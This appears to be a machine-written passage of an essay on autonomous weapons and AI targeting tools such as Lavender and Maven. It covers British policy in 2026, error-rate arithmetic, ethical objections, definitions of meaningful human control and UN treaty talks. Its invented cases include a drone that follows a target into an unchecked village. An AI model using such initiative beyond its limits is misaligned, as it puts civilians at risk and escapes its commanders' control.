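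But a weapon that can operate without a link may also be impossible to call back. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator. Jamming can also affect more than the link. When a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May 2026, one possible explanation was that Russian interference had confused autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an Italian report. Commanders still have a choice when links are jammed, because a drone that loses contact could abandon the attack instead, though this would sacrifice some military value, perhaps a great deal.

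The last part of the argument is that adversaries will not restrain themselves. Omand says that Russia and China have already fielded weapons with no human in the loop, and Knighton says that Britain's adversaries do not share its ethical limits. If so, a country may need faster defences. But a state still has duties to civilians when its enemy breaks the law. Every government can also make the same argument about its rivals, which pushes all of them towards fewer limits. Omand sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning these weapons. He may be right about a ban, though the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have since agreed to develop some kind of instrument.

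### Britain's debate in 2026

These arguments became a practical question in Britain in 2026, when newspapers reported that officials might drop the requirement that a human always choose the target. The existing policy, from 2022, is looser than that requirement, because it calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets without specifying what the human must do.

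TecnoAndroid reports that the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February because it thought they were out of date. In late May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told a drone conference in Riga that there should normally be human supervision, but that Britain needed to be able to remove it in some circumstances because its adversaries might not observe the same limits. The Mexican report *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, from Info7, also cites a recent British statement to a UN body that the country neither has autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision nor plans to develop them. Carns denied any conflict with government policy, according to the Greek paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026). His denial is plausible only because the policy is so flexible. If no human involvement could count as "appropriate"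 in an emergency, the policy would rule out very little.

In his speech on 10 June, Knighton used a different standard, promising "clear human accountability for any decision about the application of lethal force". A commander could meet that standard by answering for a weapon whose individual targets she never saw, so a government can keep the promise and still let machines choose whom to attack. The Utrecht legal scholar Jessica Dorsey warned that the change Carns described could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

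Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary since the start of the summer (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The investment continued, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. It also describes an agreement, signed in August, that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

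Another minister, Luke Pollard, has since told Parliament that autonomous weapons can reduce risks to personnel and help forces operate where an enemy denies them access. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that he also said weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement, and that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an international instrument. So the 2022 wording still stands, and ministers have not said publicly which emergencies would justify removing human involvement.

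### When fewer errors per strike mean more deaths

Even if machines have a lower error rate than people, they may not reduce harm, because an army may carry out more strikes with them. The number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. Suppose that people without the machine carry out 100 strikes and get 10% of them wrong, which makes 10 wrongful strikes. If a machine halves the error rate to 5% but the army now carries out 1,000 strikes, there are 50 wrongful strikes, five times as many as before.

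If strikes increase tenfold, the error rate has to fall to a tenth, here from 10% to 1%, to keep the number of wrongful strikes level. This assumes that each mistake kills the same number of people and that the extra targets are as easy to identify as the first hundred. An army that has already struck its clearest targets will probably find the next ones harder to identify.

*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former military chief, said the army had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in one day during an operation in May 2021. If half of the old targets had been wrong, the army would have made 25 mistakes a year. A system that produced 100 targets a day for a year with an error rate of only 1% would make 365 mistakes. These figures refer to proposed targets, which may never be attacked, and nobody has shown that the army kept up that pace.

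*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* also reports that, according to intelligence sources, an internal assessment found about one in ten of the Lavender system's identifications to be wrong. Across 37,000 names, that would be about 3,700 people. Nobody has independently audited the error rate, and Israel says that being listed does not by itself make a person a lawful target.

Defenders of machines reasonably reply that governments choose how many strikes to make, and using software does not oblige them to attack 1,000 targets. If the army in the example had adopted the machine and kept to 100 strikes, it would have made 5 mistakes instead of 10. It could also have used the hours it saved to check each target again. If an army has a fixed list of targets, attacking them in a week instead of a year adds no mistakes and might shorten the war.

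This reply supports the argument for replacing people in strikes that would have happened anyway, but not in the other 900. People would not have carried out those strikes, so the machine adds 45 wrongful ones. A government might still defend the 900 strikes by what they achieve militarily, but it could no longer say that the machine was saving civilians.

The reply also assumes that governments will limit the number of strikes, which they seldom promise to do when they buy these systems. Britain's 2025 defence review set out to make its forces ten times more lethal within a decade. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry chose 26 companies for Asgard, a targeting programme meant to help the army find and strike enemies faster and at greater distances. Faster targeting could kill fewer civilians if the error rate fell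 by more than the number of strikes rose, so critics of the programme go too far when they say it will inevitably kill more. But the programme's stated aims do not limit the number of strikes.

A government would have to count the civilians its strikes kill, with and without the machines, to find out which effect is larger. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the research group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, ministers cannot show that a system saved lives, even if they can show that it found targets faster.

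## The case against letting machines decide who dies

Some critics would reject an autonomous weapon even if casualty counts showed that it saved lives. For example, a loitering munition circling over a road might detect a man with a rifle, match the sensor readings to its target profile and kill him. Even if he was an enemy soldier, no civilians were nearby and a sniper could lawfully have shot him, these critics would say that his death involved a wrong that the sniper's shot would not.

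These objections do not depend on what the technology can do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes them as gaining prominence because it is fairly easy to imagine a machine that lawfully defends a warship against attacking aircraft. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners should put human dignity first, since anyone who opposes these weapons because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers will have to accept them once the weapons can do so.

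Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to let machines decide who dies. Their objections differ in how far they apply to systems such as Maven and Lavender, where a person still approves the strike.

### Killed as a data point

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that killing by machine wrongs the victim, who becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and has no chance of appealing to the humanity of his enemy. Such appeals sometimes work. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled that he decided not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. No target profile would include such a detail. Heyns also thought that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary and deprives the people in whose name it is done of their own chance to act morally.

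The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that an attacker does wrong by taking a life without an informed and considered human judgement, which the law of war already presupposes. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains this with the Red Cross guidelines on when a civilian becomes a lawful target. The civilian's actions must do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. If a farmer is digging beside a road at night, someone has to interpret what he is doing before applying any of these conditions. Asaro says such rules are nothing like the rules of chess. The actions of the man with the rifle need much less interpretation, but on Asaro's view somebody must still make the judgement.

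The obvious objection is that ordinary weapons do no better. If a gun crew 20 kilometres away had shelled the road, they would never have seen the man, and he could not have appealed to them. A landmine would have killed whoever stepped on it. Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concludes that they do offend against dignity but are not unique in this. One could say that all killing in war violates dignity, or that any weapon causing extreme suffering or humiliation does, but neither view applies only to autonomous weapons. To object to them in particular, one has to hold that death by algorithm is a special kind of insult, and Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting this begs the question.

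The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher tries to define dignity more exactly, as a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated and the right not to be used merely as a means. Autonomous weapons could violate these rights by keeping civilians in constant dread, but so could drones with human pilots.

Defenders of the dignity argument can reply to the shell example that the officer who ordered the barrage judged this stretch of road worth attacking at this moment, whereas the person who launched the munition judged only that a certain kind of target was worth attacking. By this reasoning, the munition belongs in the same class as the landmine. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines keep killing civilians after a war ends, so the ban gives the dignity argument only limited support.

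The dignity argument is harder to apply to frightened soldiers. An exhausted 19-year-old who fires on a family's car at a checkpoint may deliberate no more than a machine does. One can reply that he had a duty to the family to consider whether to fire, and failed in it, whereas a machine cannot have duties. That matters for how we judge the killer, but it is hard to see why it should matter much to the family, particularly if a robot would have waited. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing when a machine would replace a person who can see the target and might show mercy, and much weaker when it would replace an artillery barrage.

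Sharkey would rather rely on the claim that machines cannot understand situations well enough to follow the law, whereas Rosert and Sauer advise relying mainly on human dignity. Sharkey's argument becomes weaker wherever machines become reliable, and Rosert and Sauer's depends on a concept whose meaning people have never agreed on.

In *War criminality* (2022), the campaign group Article 36 wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, but not those that target military vehicles. That distinction is workable for a treaty. But a tank's crew also die because their vehicle matched a profile, and it is unclear why their dignity should count for less.

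Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but it reduced named people in Gaza to a score. The objection that people are killed as data points applies more to Lavender than to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Heyns would probably have accepted this, since he wanted meaningful human control over artificial intelligence in general.

### Killing for the right reason

Bradley Strawser, who argued for a duty to use drones, is also one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons. He set out his objection with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in a 2015 article, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army. He obeys the rules of war and kills only lawful targets, but he does not care about the value of human life. Many people would feel uneasy about sending him to kill, even if his record were spotless. The three philosophers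 explain this unease by arguing that a person who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons, for example because the enemy soldier threatens others in an unjust cause. A machine, however accurate, resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons.

Nobody minds that a bullet has no reasons, because the person who fires it has them and the bullet does not select anybody. When a munition selects the target, the officer who launches it has reasons for the mission and for the target profile, but none concerning the particular man selected, because she did not know about him.

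The reply works, though it leaves open how much the missing reason matters. If the sociopath were the better shot and killed fewer bystanders, the people living along the road would have good grounds to prefer him to a comrade with better motives. The argument gives a reason against autonomous weapons, but saving a substantial number of civilian lives would probably outweigh it.

The same article also argues that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) makes a similar point against Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack before a robot fires. Whether a killing is murder depends on intentions, rights and legitimacy, and the program would have to track all of these in the real world. Some engineers propose that the weapon should refer difficult cases to a human. A machine that lacks moral judgement could not do this,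 because recognising that a case is ethically difficult takes the same kind of judgement as resolving it.

Sparrow thought machines would not manage this in the foreseeable future unless they reached human-level general intelligence. He wrote before language models could discuss moral problems at length. Language models may still judge badly in combat, but his forecast is less secure than it was. The claim about acting for reasons does not depend on such forecasts.

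When software only recommends a target, a person acts, and whether she has good reasons depends on what she knows about the target. If his file shows that he carried rockets to a launcher last night, she can act on that fact. But she may have only a high score. Her reason for killing him is then that a program rated him highly, and she may be unable to name anything he did. The moral-reasons argument therefore applies to recommendations that the user cannot examine, and hardly at all to a system that displays its evidence.

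### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow concedes that machines may identify targets more reliably than people in a few settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on artillery. But he argues that even in these settings there is something wrong with letting machines kill.

Sparrow starts with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of why the rules of war forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good than harm. Nagel answers that people owe one another respect as persons, even when they are enemies. Hostile treatment of a person should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier can kill an enemy and still meet this standard if he recognises the enemy as a person and has considered whether he may attack him. When a machine picks the target, Sparrow says, "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether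 that person should live.

Sparrow raises the main objection himself. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows whom it will kill, and a person who lays a mine cannot know. If these people can respect their victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, because the weapon is her tool. Sparrow's partial answer is that the more a machine decides, the less plausible it is that the machine merely carries out her intention. (He has argued elsewhere that this may leave nobody responsible for what the machine does.) But he accepts that some planned weapons will have no agency of their own, and his answer fails for those.

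He then falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. Similarly, he suggests, people generally feel that sending a robot to kill a man treats him like vermin. This could make the weapon wrong even if its missile is identical to one fired from a crewed helicopter.

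Jenkins and Purves replied in 2016 that using autonomous weapons expresses the same attitude as using accepted ones. They added that respect could even be a reason to use such a weapon if it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. This is a powerful reply, because an army that rejected the weapon out of respect for its enemies would then kill more civilians. Sparrow's comparison with chemical weapons suggests an answer. Armies give up poison gas altogether, without working out for each battle whether it might spare more civilians than shelling would.

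Conventions change, however. Most naval officers no longer consider submarines dishonourable, as they once did. This version of the argument partly depends on what the public thinks, and it will lose its basis if people become used to autonomous weapons. It also hardly applies to decision-support software, unless people come to see the same contempt in a strike that a human officer approved.

### Dispassionate killing

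In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American airman tormented by his minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that modern technology could turn people into something like screws in a machine, helping to do terrible things indirectly and without knowing it. Renic and Schwarz begin *Crimes of Dispassion* with this exchange to challenge Arkin's view that war crimes come mainly from fear, anger and revenge. Many of the worst crimes in history were systematic, with officials sorting people into categories and others processing them according to procedure.

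According to this argument, the system first turns people into objects that fit or do not fit a category, which makes it easier to disregard their rights. The work then becomes routine, and those who carry it out feel less control over the result and less responsibility for it. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research group at Utrecht University, notes that the comparison extends to how the Nazis classified people, and that on this account both perpetrators and victims are dehumanised. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) connects the argument with the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on how routine and dehumanisation weaken inhibitions against violence. It adds the idea of "moral deskilling", meaning that people who stop making moral decisions become worse at them.

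One objection to the Nazi comparison is that those officials meant to murder innocent people and used paperwork to do it, while an army that programs a machine to spare civilians has the opposite aim. In 2023, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued more broadly that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion, though real soldiers under fire often do none of this. Schwarz and Renic answered him in the same journal in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

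The best reason to take the argument seriously is that a government's aims can change. A government that orders a massacre needs many people to obey, and some of them may refuse, so human reluctance is a safeguard. A machine's ethical governor could be programmed to refuse too, but the government that owns the machine could rewrite the program.

Unlike the arguments from dignity and respect, this one predicts that armies which kill through such systems will become less restrained over time, so evidence could count against it. The historical cases show that orderly procedures can help people commit atrocities, but not how often automation would have this effect in an army that trains its officers in the law and punishes violations.

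It is also the argument that applies most directly to decision support. Elke Schwarz says in Tank's *Elke Schwarz* that systems such as Lavender marginalise human agency and place the human in an accelerated chain of action that erodes restraint. Unlike an autonomous weapon, decision support keeps a person who might hesitate, but that person has hundreds of names to review and gets into the habit of approving them. The reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's names fit this description, but they come from a few people in one army and cannot show how those officers would have behaved without the software.

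### The public conscience

Religious and humanitarian bodies have repeated these objections in plainer terms. In January 2025 the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, restated Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026) describes a statement that Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, issued before the November 2026 treaty conference. The organisation warned that autonomous targeting can erase the individual behind the data and trivialise killing, and said that decisions with profound implications for human life "must never be handed over to AI". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a binding treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and the Red Cross emphasises the danger that unpredictable AI poses to civilians.

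Such statements may have some legal weight because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Its modern version, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in a 2018 report that called for a ban on "killer robots".

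Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. Some think it only prevents states from claiming that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed, while others think public conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful. The second reading requires some way of finding out what the public conscience is. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this question in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015) and thought that the clause, like the idea of dignity, needed further clarification.

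For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Separate questions measured opposition in principle.

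The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The results for four of the countries show how much the answers depended on the question.

| Average answer, 1 to 7 | Germany | UK | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.13 | 6.05 | 5.71 |
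| Appropriate: AI identifies targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Appropriate: AI defence system destroys enemy units unaided | 4.15 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

People endorsed the principle almost as strongly as the scale allowed, but gave a middling rating to a machine that would violate it. Some may have pictured a system that shoots down missiles, because the question mentioned defence and "enemy units" without saying that anybody would die. Jungherr and colleagues expect that answers to a question about an offensive weapon would be more strongly linked to opposition in principle. More than a fifth of the British and American respondents did not rate the autonomous system, although over 90 per cent answered the question about the principle.

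People who were opposed in principle tended to rate the autonomous system lower, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the link between ratings and the belief that AI benefits society. Across all six uses together, opposition in principle was almost unrelated to ratings. The survey cannot show what caused people's views, and it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose citizens know these weapons best. Interviewing ended on 2 March, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so most respondents probably answered before they could have heard of it.

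These results complicate the argument from the Martens clause. They support the claim that people everywhere in the sample are most uneasy about lethal force without human oversight, but unease is weaker than the "dictates of public conscience" that the clause invokes. They also complicate Sparrow's argument, which took an earlier survey's finding of widespread hostility as evidence that people see these weapons as disrespectful. And they give very little support to critics of Maven and Lavender, because average ratings for AI that identifies air-strike targets were above the middle of the scale in all nine countries.

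## The case for reliance under human control

Many people who distrust autonomous weapons would still let software inform a strike, and sometimes let a weapon carry one out, provided that people keep enough control over the use of force to be held responsible for it. On this view, a ship's crew may let an automatic gun shoot down incoming missiles, and an analyst may use Maven to sort drone footage, but an army may not send a weapon into a town to find and kill people on its own.

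The position has wide support, partly because it gives both sides something they want. It lets an army use a machine that makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers, while a person must still have her own reasons for each use of force. The position depends on how much human control is enough. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and say that it still has no generally accepted definition.

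An invented mission helps to compare the competing definitions. An officer wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides missiles towards her side's aircraft. She launches a loitering drone over a valley of 12 square kilometres, where images taken that morning showed people only at a farm at the eastern end. For up to 40 minutes, the drone will search for a truck with a raised antenna that transmits on the radar's frequency, and it will dive into the first one it finds. The enemy is jamming the area, so after the launch she cannot receive the drone's sensor data or call it back.

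### What counts as enough control

Article 36 originally asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. In later papers it explained the idea through two cases it expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a weapon applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation. In a 2016 paper, the group concluded that control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and a system of accountability.

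The officer knows what she wants to hit and has good information about the valley, but she cannot intervene. Her control over an individual attack is also debatable, because she chose a valley and a kind of truck and left the drone to find the truck. Article 36 would probably want a working link to the drone, or at least a much smaller search area. The fire button example also applies to decision support. An analyst who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name on Lavender's list belongs to a man is doing something similar.

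Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long it operates, over what area and on what scale, and that they keep it away from civilians. It also recommends that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. These limits make it easier for a commander to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. A commander can form a fair idea of what a drone might meet in one valley in 40 minutes, but not in a whole province over a week.

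The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because the use of other objects can change. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it. The radar truck is military by nature, so it passes this test. If the officer had set the drone to look for men with rifles, the ICRC would prohibit the mission outright. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would pose no serious risk to civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and criminals.

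Outsiders can check these limits more easily than they can check anyone's state of mind, because a search area and a time limit leave a record. The limits would restrict armies considerably, however, since much of any enemy force consists of people on foot. The officer could also keep to every limit on area and time without thinking carefully about the farm.

The United States uses a looser standard. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, though senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before fielding. American officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement through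 design, testing and the decision to launch. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

The drone mission would probably meet this standard if the Pentagon had tested and approved the drone. Some flexibility is sensible, since there is time for a person to approve a planned attack but not a ship's defensive fire. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. The word "appropriate" is also subjective and ambiguous, the same faults that the United States, according to Liu and Xu, finds in "meaningful human control".

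In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the word "control". They define control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argue that this oversight wastes the speed of autonomous machines and may be impossible under jamming. They prefer mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them work out how. Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions that would fix in advance what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their doctors.

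Hepworth and colleagues give the worked example of a robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to consult him before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the robot goes ahead even though its message to the commander fails to get through. The commander approves the detour afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the kind of initiative one would expect from a human subordinate.

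Similar initiative in the radar drone would be alarming. Suppose the radar has moved just outside the valley, to a village the officer has not checked. She wants the radar destroyed, so a drone that reasoned from her intent might follow it there and kill people she had deliberately kept out of danger. Directive 3000.09 would require the drone to stop or ask. The command model therefore seems better suited to transport than to attack, unless the commander can set limits that the machine may never relax. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines in the same way. Although a commander can have confidence in a robot, it cannot share his experience or beliefs.

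### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the best-known philosophical definition of meaningful human control, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise the theory, a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if she acts through a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons, especially strong ones. A driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control even if no child ever runs into the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to systems of people and machines.

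Their tracking condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by asking whether the system would behave differently if the facts changed. If the radar truck stands alone in a field, the officer has good reason to attack it. If a family from the farm has stopped beside it, she has a strong reason to hold back. A drone that would dive in both cases fails to track that reason. Her side's engineers could program it to break off whenever it detects people on foot, but the radar's crew are also on foot, so the drone would have to tell crew from civilians or miss many of its targets. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire 20 minutes after the launch, a better camera would not help, because the officer could not contact the drone.

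The mission can meet the condition better with the same drone. The officer could choose a valley with no farm and limit the search to 10 minutes instead of 40, so that the situation is less likely to change before the drone attacks. The drone would still be unable to recognise a family or a ceasefire, but that would seldom matter. This is a strong argument for the ICRC's limits, which allow a simple machine to act as its user's reasons require by restricting the circumstances in which it works.

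It is harder to say whose reasons should count. A weapon could faithfully follow the wishes of a commander who does not care about the farm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not call this meaningful control, because they require the weapon to follow the *relevant* moral reasons. Somebody must then make a moral judgement about which reasons are relevant. Engineers can test whether a drone recognises a child, but they cannot determine by testing how much risk to a child the officer may accept.

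The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what its effects may be, and must appreciate that others may justifiably hold her responsible. Suppose the drone hits a well-drilling truck with a raised mast and a radio, and kills two workers. The officer had trained on a version of the software that would have ignored such a truck. A month before the mission, an engineer had widened the range of frequencies that the drone accepts. He knew that it might now mistake such a truck for a target, but he thought that the navy would use it at sea. Neither the engineer, who understood the drone, nor the officer, who understood the valley, was in a position to foresee the mistake.

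The mission therefore fails the tracing condition, although the officer's name is on the order. It would have passed if somebody had told her about the change and trained her to allow for it, because she could then have asked whether anyone was drilling in the valley. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots similarly calls users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). Hepworth and colleagues prefer to hold the whole military unit accountable, but that would meet the tracing condition only if at least one member of the unit had the necessary understanding.

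A mission can meet one condition without the other. If the officer knew that her drone would ignore a family beside the truck and launched it anyway, people would know whom to blame, but the drone would still not track the reason to spare the family.

By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, the Minab strike was probably not under meaningful human control, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. Despite its human reviews, the process did not respond to the strongest possible reason against the attack, that the building was a school. Some of the staff also reportedly misunderstood what Maven could do. Supporters of human control can conclude that armies need better-informed reviewers with more time. Some critics conclude instead that no individual in a modern headquarters has this kind of control.

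### Prohibitions, restrictions and the word "negotiate"

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and in 2016 set up the group of experts that has done most of the work since. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) reports that a clear majority of the states present wanted a treaty, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any new measures. The convention works by consensus, so the proposal went no further.

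Many states have since settled on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they disagree about what to prohibit. A December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS would prohibit states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, except a minimum number for training and countermeasures. This would add a little to the present law, which already forbids using such weapons unlawfully. The ICRC wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, even if someone could in principle use one lawfully. It also wants to restore the December draft's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, which had been removed by July 2026.

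During the talks, the experts replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 they agreed a final report, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But the group removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those four properties matter a great deal for the tracing condition, because nobody can understand the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

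Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. According to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic United Nations transcript of a meeting a week after the report, the French delegate listed limits on such changes among the elements still missing. Human Rights Watch also asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the American delegate gave the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". Turkey stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

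Outside the convention, states can pass resolutions in the UN General Assembly by majority vote. These express a political view but are not binding. The 2023 and 2026 votes below took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and from a Mexican report, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

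| Year | What the resolution called for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | Informal talks on military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals on autonomous weapons barely changed between 2023 and October 2026, but the opponents did. The five states that voted against in 2023 included India but not the United States. In October 2026 the five were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained both times.

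These votes overstate support for a binding treaty, because a state can vote for negotiations in New York without pressing for them in Geneva. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had expressed support for moving to negotiations by September, though 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Austria had argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The chair of the expert group told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of new rules see possible gaps in accountability because existing law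 binds states and individuals, not machines.

Russia replied in September that existing law is enough, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, and in October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. India did not want a treaty to stigmatise new technology or hold back research, and it pointed out that countries face different threats.

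Other governments' positions are less clear. China says it favours a binding instrument once "conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri describes as calculated ambiguity. France told the September meeting that the new mandate could be to negotiate. Yet RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in the Guardian, lists France with Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. According to the same report, Russia deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept.

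Some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the parties compromised on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. The experts now have two years to develop it, and they will also recommend whether it should be binding. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the consensus rule has not changed, so Russia or any other party could block one again in 2028.

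Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in another forum, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that this would split the discussion and leave out states with different security interests. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would bind few of the states most involved in developing these weapons, though it might still make them less respectable.

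### Recommendations, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

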